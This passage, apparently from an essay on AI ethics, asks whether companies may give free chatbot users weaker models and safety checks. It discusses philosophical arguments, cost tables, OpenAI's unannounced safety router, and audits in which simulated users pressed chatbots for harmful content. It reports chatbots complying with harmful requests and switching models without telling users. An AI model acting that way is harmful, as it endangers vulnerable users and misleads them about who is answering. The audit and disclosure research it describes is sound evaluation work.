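OpenAI doesn't have to offer a free plan, so it could argue that free users have no grounds for complaint, since a weaker chatbot is better than none. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed the principle behind this argument in his work on exploitation and called it the *non-worseness claim*. Under this principle, if A has a right not to deal with B, then making a deal can't be morally worse than making no deal, as long as B agrees to it, B ends up better off and nobody else suffers.

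If companies could only offer free users their best model, most would probably stop serving them. Someone with no doctor nearby and no money for a subscription would then lose a useful source of advice, and no subscriber would benefit.

OpenAI has defended the free plan by comparing it with what free users had before, whereas the non-worseness claim compares it with having no free plan. After The Decoder described free users as restricted to a weaker model, the company replied that their capabilities had only grown. The Decoder accepted that Luna improved on the previous free model but maintained that the gap between plans was real. Luna also gave more unsafe replies than its predecessor in the self-harm test. When GPT-6 Luna followed in September, the only independent measurement available showed that it had regressed, according to Digital Matters.

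There are good reasons to doubt the non-worseness claim itself. A café owner is free never to open. But if the owner opens and serves only White customers, the owner wrongs Black people, even though they have no less access to coffee than if the café had never opened.

The philosopher Joe Horton gave another kind of counterexample in 2017. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both, but only by letting their own arms be crushed. The passer-by is morally allowed to refuse because the sacrifice is so great. But if they accept it, it would be wrong to save only one child when saving the other would require no further sacrifice.

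A company that offers a free plan is in a similar position when it can add a safeguard at almost no cost. It may have had no duty to offer the plan, but once it does, it has no good reason to leave the safeguard out. Horton's example doesn't imply that the company must give everyone Sol, which costs far more to run than Luna.

The claim also assumes that free users are better off with the service than without it. This is probably true of most of them, but it may be false of someone whose delusion the chatbot encourages. Without the chatbot, that person might have talked to a friend or a doctor. The benefits to other users don't make up for that person's loss.

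People also change their behaviour when they rely on a service. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had no legal duty to post a watchman at a road crossing but regularly did so. A man who knew about the watchman was riding in a truck that drove onto the crossing after the watchman gave no warning, and a train hit it. An American appeals court held that the railway owed a duty of care to people who knew of the practice and relied on it. The man would have been safer if there had never been a watchman, because he would have expected to look out for trains himself.

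A parent who has used a free chatbot for a year may similarly have stopped calling a nurse helpline. If the chatbot then misses a sign of meningitis, the fair comparison is with what the parent would have done without the chatbot. More than 300 million people a week use ChatGPT for health information, and OpenAI encourages this kind of reliance by promoting it for that purpose.

Relying on an AI is riskier when users can't judge the quality of its answers. The Decoder says that many people don't notice the gap between plans because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". A free answer can be as fluent and confident as a paid one but leave out the detail that matters. Someone who thinks they already have the best answer has less reason to check it with a pharmacist than someone who knows a stronger model might answer differently. When users don't know about the gap, their agreement to use the free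 plan is weaker evidence that they accepted its risks.

### Subscribers who pay for free users

Another defence of unequal plans is that the profit from subscribers covers the cost of serving free users, an arrangement called a *cross-subsidy*. If nobody could buy a better model, fewer people would subscribe, and the company would have less money for the free plan. Free users might then get worse service than they do under unequal plans.

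A simple example shows how much depends on the cost of the free model. Dolan quotes Jutla as saying that ChatGPT has 900 million users and 50 million subscribers, or 17 free users for every subscriber. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve, $12 is left. The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna, as in OpenAI's prices for developers.

| Service for 17 free users | Monthly cost per free user | Cost per subscriber | Left from the $12 |
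|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $0.20 | $3.40 | $8.60 |
| Luna with 20% more compute for safety | $0.24 | $4.08 | $7.92 |
| Sol | $4.00 | $68.00 | −$56.00 |

The subscription easily covers the cost of Luna for everyone but falls far short of the cost of Sol. This is a good reason to give free users a cheaper model, but not weaker safety checks, since generous extra checking would cost each subscriber only 68 cents a month.

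Subscriptions may not cover the free plan at all. OpenAI's heavy spending on compute suggests that investors are paying part of the cost. Free users also give the company something in return, such as a larger audience and, depending on their settings, conversations it can use to train models.

The cross-subsidy also depends on people being willing to pay for the better service. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit explained why some railways left their third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but people who could afford second class might have stopped buying it if third class had been comfortable, so the companies kept poor passengers uncomfortable to deter richer ones from travelling third class.

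Economists call a product that a company has deliberately made worse a *damaged good*. In 1990 IBM sold a cheaper laser printer that was almost the same as its faster one but contained instructions that slowed it down. Selling a damaged good can benefit buyers who couldn't afford the original, if the company would otherwise have sold only the expensive version. The practice is harder to defend when the company withholds something that protects people from serious harm.

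Luna doesn't look like a damaged good, because it is cheaper to run. A limit on file uploads or a slower queue might be partly a way to sell subscriptions, and that is usually acceptable. But few people subscribe to get better replies during a mental health crisis, and those who will need them may not know it beforehand. Withholding those replies from free users would therefore raise little money for the free plan. The cross-subsidy argument works best for features people knowingly pay for, which are mostly ones others can live without.

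### Seat class and seat belts

Airlines charge more for wider seats and better meals, but they fit a seat belt to every seat. Hardly any economy passengers feel wronged by the champagne in first class, while charging extra for seat belts would cause outrage. Passengers can see how wide a seat is and decide whether more room is worth the money, but a missing belt may make no difference for years before it kills someone.

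Many of the advantages of a paid ChatGPT plan are conveniences, such as longer voice conversations, faster replies from Astra and better help with spreadsheets. People without them may lose time or money, but they usually know what they are missing. Recognising that a user may be suicidal, refusing to encourage a delusion and avoiding a dangerous mistake about a common medicine are basic protections, and the safety floor should cover them on every plan.

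The seat belt comparison is less helpful for difficult medical questions, because a better model can improve the answer to almost any of them and no single safeguard would close the gap. Luna's ten-point deficit on clinicians' questions might matter little to a doctor who can check the answer, but a patient with a complicated illness may ask similar questions and have nobody to consult. A provider therefore can't treat all of the extra quality as a luxury, though it could only remove the gap completely by giving everyone the expensive model.

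A provider could instead send only the most serious questions to the stronger model, whatever plan the user has. If 1% of free users' messages went to a model that costs 20 times as much, the cost of answering them all would rise by 19%. If the router were less accurate and sent 5%, the cost would nearly double. Both figures assume messages of equal length. OpenAI removed automatic routing for free users partly because of the added cost and wait, but a narrow rule for serious questions would avoid much of that cost and waiting.

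The history of car safety offers a reason not to demand the same protection on every plan at once. Manufacturers have often introduced new safety equipment in expensive cars and added it to cheaper ones as it became more affordable. Early buyers helped pay for its development, and requiring manufacturers to put it in every car or none could have delayed it for everyone. A chatbot company might similarly try a costly new safeguard on its paid plans first. That would be much harder to defend if the free plan fell below the safety floor in the meantime, or if the company still limited the safeguard to subscribers after it had become cheap.

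## Who decides and what users should be told

Two people can agree on every fact about ChatGPT's subscription plans and still disagree about what OpenAI owes its free users. A utilitarian might accept a weak free service because it helps the most people, while a prioritarian might want to spend more on those who get the worst answers. Both views have good arguments, and a company has to decide whether to use a router before philosophers settle the disagreement.

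Health insurers face the same problem when they refuse to pay for a treatment. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an approach called *accountability for reasonableness*. People who disagree about the principles of rationing may still agree on a fair way to decide, which gives them a reason to accept decisions that go against them. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* lists four conditions for a fair process. The last column of the table applies them to a router.

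| Condition | Requirement | Example for a router |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them | The company publishes its routing rules and labels switched replies |
| Relevance | The reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Danger to life counts, but dislike of a dialect does not |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions, and new arguments can change them | Users can ask for the stronger model, and the company changes rules that work badly |
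| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure the process meets the other conditions | An independent auditor checks the router |

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes fair-minded people as those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Such people could accept an insurer's refusal to cover a drug because it rarely works, but not because the insurer dislikes the patients who need it.

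The framework influenced how NICE brings social values into its decisions in England, according to *Priority Setting in Health Care*. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found that 12 of 16 studies evaluating how health organisations set priorities used it.

These evaluations often find weaknesses. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* reports that most expert panels in an Ontario programme to reduce waiting times used similar reasons but didn't state them or apply them consistently, and that the public took no part. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two studies of intensive care that found problems with publicity and appeals. Intensive care is probably the closest parallel to a router, because staff have to decide quickly and may have little time to explain.

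A fair procedure can still produce an unjust result. Suppose a company publishes its reasons for spending little on Khmer, hears every appeal and passes an outside inspection. If its chatbot still gives Khmer speakers dangerous advice about medicines, the fair procedure doesn't make that acceptable. *The ethical canary* adds that people also disagree about which procedures are fair, and that it is often unclear which reasons are relevant. For example, a company and its free users might sincerely disagree about whether ability to pay is a relevant reason for giving free users lighter safety checks.

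*Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* argues that health services need both a fair process and judgements about the right result. The same seems true of AI. A safety floor would limit what any procedure could decide. The procedure could then settle less clear-cut questions, such as how much extra weight to give badly served groups above the floor.

### Unannounced model switches in ChatGPT

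In September 2025, OpenAI's routing of messages from people in distress to another model caused a dispute about disclosure. OpenAI had announced the routing at the start of the month, but ChatGPT didn't notify users when it began switching their messages. Some of them discovered the switches on 27 September.

Lex (2025) investigated the next day and found, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, that ChatGPT was sending messages meant for GPT-5 Auto to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reported that harmless messages could trigger the switch if they were emotional, personal, or about the model's own persona or awareness. A second model seemed to handle requests for things that might be illegal. These findings come from users who could see only part of the system, so they don't establish how often ChatGPT switched models.

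Turley said in the statement reproduced by Willison that the switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Many paying subscribers were still angry because they had chosen a model and couldn't turn the switching off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and wanted adults to choose the model that fitted their own "risk tolerance". Others found the system patronising.

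OpenAI had a reasonable answer to the complaint about overriding people's choices, since someone in a crisis may be unable to compare models. Its answer to the complaint about secrecy was much weaker, because people ask which model is active only if they suspect a switch. Someone who doesn't may judge GPT-4o by a reply that another model wrote.

A label on each switched reply would have met most of the objection to secrecy. The wording would need care, because "we have flagged this conversation" could make a distressed person stop talking. A label saying "A different model answered this message", with a link to the reasons, would probably be enough.

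### Reasons, appeals and enforcement

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) argues that people who make decisions with algorithms should justify those decisions by *public reason*, meaning principles that people with different moral views can all accept. Cost, waiting time and danger to life seem to pass this test. The fact that speakers of a language rarely subscribe probably doesn't, at least as a reason for giving them weaker protection.

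The company also has to give its real reasons. OpenAI said it ended automatic routing for free users because they preferred ordinary chat. If cost also influenced the decision, the publicity condition required OpenAI to say so.

An appeal against a router has to work within seconds. A button that sends one question to the stronger model would let users correct a bad decision without proving anything. If they used it for one reply in 200 and the stronger model cost 20 times as much, the appeals would add 10% to the cost of answers. But a one-click appeal would make a bioweapons check useless, so a biologist whose question the check wrongly blocked would need a human review or a vetting programme.

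Appeals also help some people more than others. A confident user who recognises a poor answer can press the button, but a parent who believes a wrong answer has no reason to. The company should therefore also check a random sample of replies that nobody complained about.

Enforcement is difficult if the company is the only judge of its own conduct. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes one alternative, Canada's Bill C-34. The bill, introduced in June 2026, would create an independent Digital Safety Commission and place safety duties on consumer chatbots. The audit also found that the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI published no data on incidents in these products and generally gave outsiders no access to the safeguards running in them.

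### Rules a company may keep secret

Fully disclosing how some safeguards work would endanger the public they protect. If a company published the exact patterns its bioweapons check detects, an attacker could rewrite a request to avoid them. Even a notice that the check has flagged a message could help an attacker, who could change one detail at a time until the notice stopped appearing.

This is a good reason to hide what triggers the check, but not to hide its existence or error rates. An attacker gains little from learning that a check wrongly blocks 4% of harmless biology questions in Hindi, but Hindi-speaking students could use that figure to complain. The case for secrecy is also weaker when a safeguard mainly protects the user. Some people might learn to avoid words that bring up a helpline number, but few would try to defeat a distress detector to hurt someone else.

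Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, suggest that companies could give some sensitive information only to auditors and public agencies. They mainly mean data about users' social groups, but the arrangement would also suit detection thresholds. An auditor could confirm that a threshold works equally well in Hindi and English without publishing it. The company should have to justify to the auditor each piece of information it withholds from the public, since it could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hide a cheaper model.

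### Different results in the app and the developer interface

Researchers usually test a model through its *API*, the interface other software uses to send it requests. This is quick and lets them specify the model. But most people use an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and a router.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the API and the app. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions from nine tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the API and five times through the app. They turned off memory and started a new chat for every question.

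Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions, but the average gap, now measured regardless of direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Differences in randomness and reasoning settings didn't explain the gap either. The apps may have used different versions of the models, but the researchers couldn't check this. They also used only one type of paid account for each company, so their results don't show whether free users get worse answers.

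Steel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API and free app used different models. In May and June 2026, they ran 420 conversations in which another model played a determined user seeking harmful content. ChatGPT fully complied in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% in the free app. The API model was GPT-5.3-chat, but the free account got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 7% of the time. Some conversations began on GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. The app's lower compliance rate could therefore be due to its safeguards, the different models or both.

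Gemini's app also alternated between two models, in a ratio of 60 to 40. The app complied in 67% of conversations, compared with 62% through the API. When Google released a newer Gemini model during the audit, the overall compliance rate through the API rose only from 58% to 62%. But harmful replies about self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while those about bullying children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but a single audit clearly can't certify a product for long.

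Neither the API nor the app is consistently safer. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusions, conspiracy beliefs or pseudoscientific ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, whereas GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app. GPT-5's behaviour through the API also changed from mostly harmful in August 2025 to mostly helpful in October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot automatically test OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations on a large scale.

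The evidence that apps filter more strictly than APIs is mixed. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API in October 2025. With GPT-4o as the judge, the app gave the more restricted reply to 18 statements in each service, while the API did so for nine in Gemini and 13 in ChatGPT. Human judges found gaps of only six to four and three to one, which could easily be chance. With Claude as the judge, the gap for ChatGPT was 78 to five, so the result depends heavily on who judges what counts as filtering.

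Differences remain in newer models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-6 Luna, and found less hostile answers through the API than in the apps.

Outsiders also face practical difficulties. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their statements by hand because the apps blocked their software. Wang and colleagues warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated testing. An auditor with a legal right of access could avoid these problems and see which model wrote each reply.

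### What companies should publish

OpenAI gives two figures for safety compute. A more useful report would break down by language and plan the share of requests that reach each tier, the safety compute used on them, and the rates of error and over-refusal. The invented figures below show why it needs all of these.

| Measure | English, free plan | Odia, free plan | Odia, paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
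| Requests that reach the stronger model | 10% | 4% | 80% |
| Safety compute as a share of inference compute | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Answers with a serious error | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Odia speakers who pay reach the stronger model 20 times as often as those who don't, but they still get nearly as many bad answers. The company would therefore help Odia speakers more by improving the models' training in Odia than by giving them free subscriptions. The first row would be misleading alone, because it suggests that the router or the price is to blame. The second row would be just as misleading alone, because free users get the same share of safety compute in both languages but less protection in Odia.

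The first two rows should come from real use. The others should come from matched test prompts, because people on different plans ask different questions. Unusable answers should count as errors. Testers need about 2,300 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, or about 185,000 prompts for 40 languages and two plans. Model fees needn't be an obstacle, since Steel and colleagues paid about $42 for some 26,000 requests. Paying speakers of 40 languages to check the answers would cost much more.

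OpenAI runs both the model and the app for ChatGPT, so it should publish the whole report. Responsibility is less clear when one company supplies a model and another builds a product with it. Raman and colleagues call the first a *provider* and the second a *deployer*. They argue that deployers should report who uses their system, what they use it for and how it personalises answers, because fairness depends on this context. Providers should disclose which deployers use their models and study how their own design choices affect fairness in other companies' products.

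A deployer, however, may not have all the information users need. Suppose a clinic in the Indian state of Odisha builds an advice service on a company's API. The clinic knows its patients' languages and can test the answers, but only the company knows whether its router sent a request to a smaller model or how much compute the safety check used. Each should report what it controls, and the company should tell the clinic which model answered each request. Otherwise, as Raman and colleagues warn, each can blame the other for a bad result.

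Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency may achieve little unless people can also get a remedy, but note that bad publicity from audits has sometimes led companies to change their systems.

### Lotteries when claims are equal

Even good public rules can leave ties. *Fair priority setting in gene-editing research* describes a hypothetical case in which three children with rare liver disorders are equally good medical candidates for a personalised treatment, but the hospital can afford to treat only one.

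The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries for such cases in the 1990 essay "Fairness". Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. The hospital can't satisfy three equal claims with one treatment, but it can partly make up for this by giving each child an equal chance. If a doctor picks a favourite, the other two children get no chance. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so this view doesn't require Taurek's coin toss between one life and five.

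Splitting compute equally is often better than a lottery, but a strong model's answer may be useless if only half of it is produced. Suppose 1,000 free users each ask an equally serious question during a busy minute, and the company can send only 100 of the questions to the stronger model. A lottery gives each question a 10% chance, whereas serving the earliest questions first would favour people with faster connections.

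The company should hold a new draw for each request. Someone who made 50 of these requests would then have only about a 0.5% chance of never reaching the stronger model. If the company drew lots once and gave the winners permanent access, 90% of users would never reach it.

Steel and colleagues found a mixture of models in ChatGPT, which they think probably came from experiments on users or changes in available capacity. Outsiders can't tell whether every free user had the same chance of getting GPT-5.5. For this to be a fair lottery, OpenAI would have to publish the odds.

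A lottery would be wrong when one user clearly has a stronger claim to the better model. Someone who has taken an overdose shouldn't have to draw lots with someone who wants a birthday poem. But routers often can't predict which of two similar questions would gain more from the stronger model, and choosing between such questions at random would lose little accuracy. Random choice would also let the company measure how much the stronger model helps speakers of each language, because chance alone would decide which of their questions that model answered.
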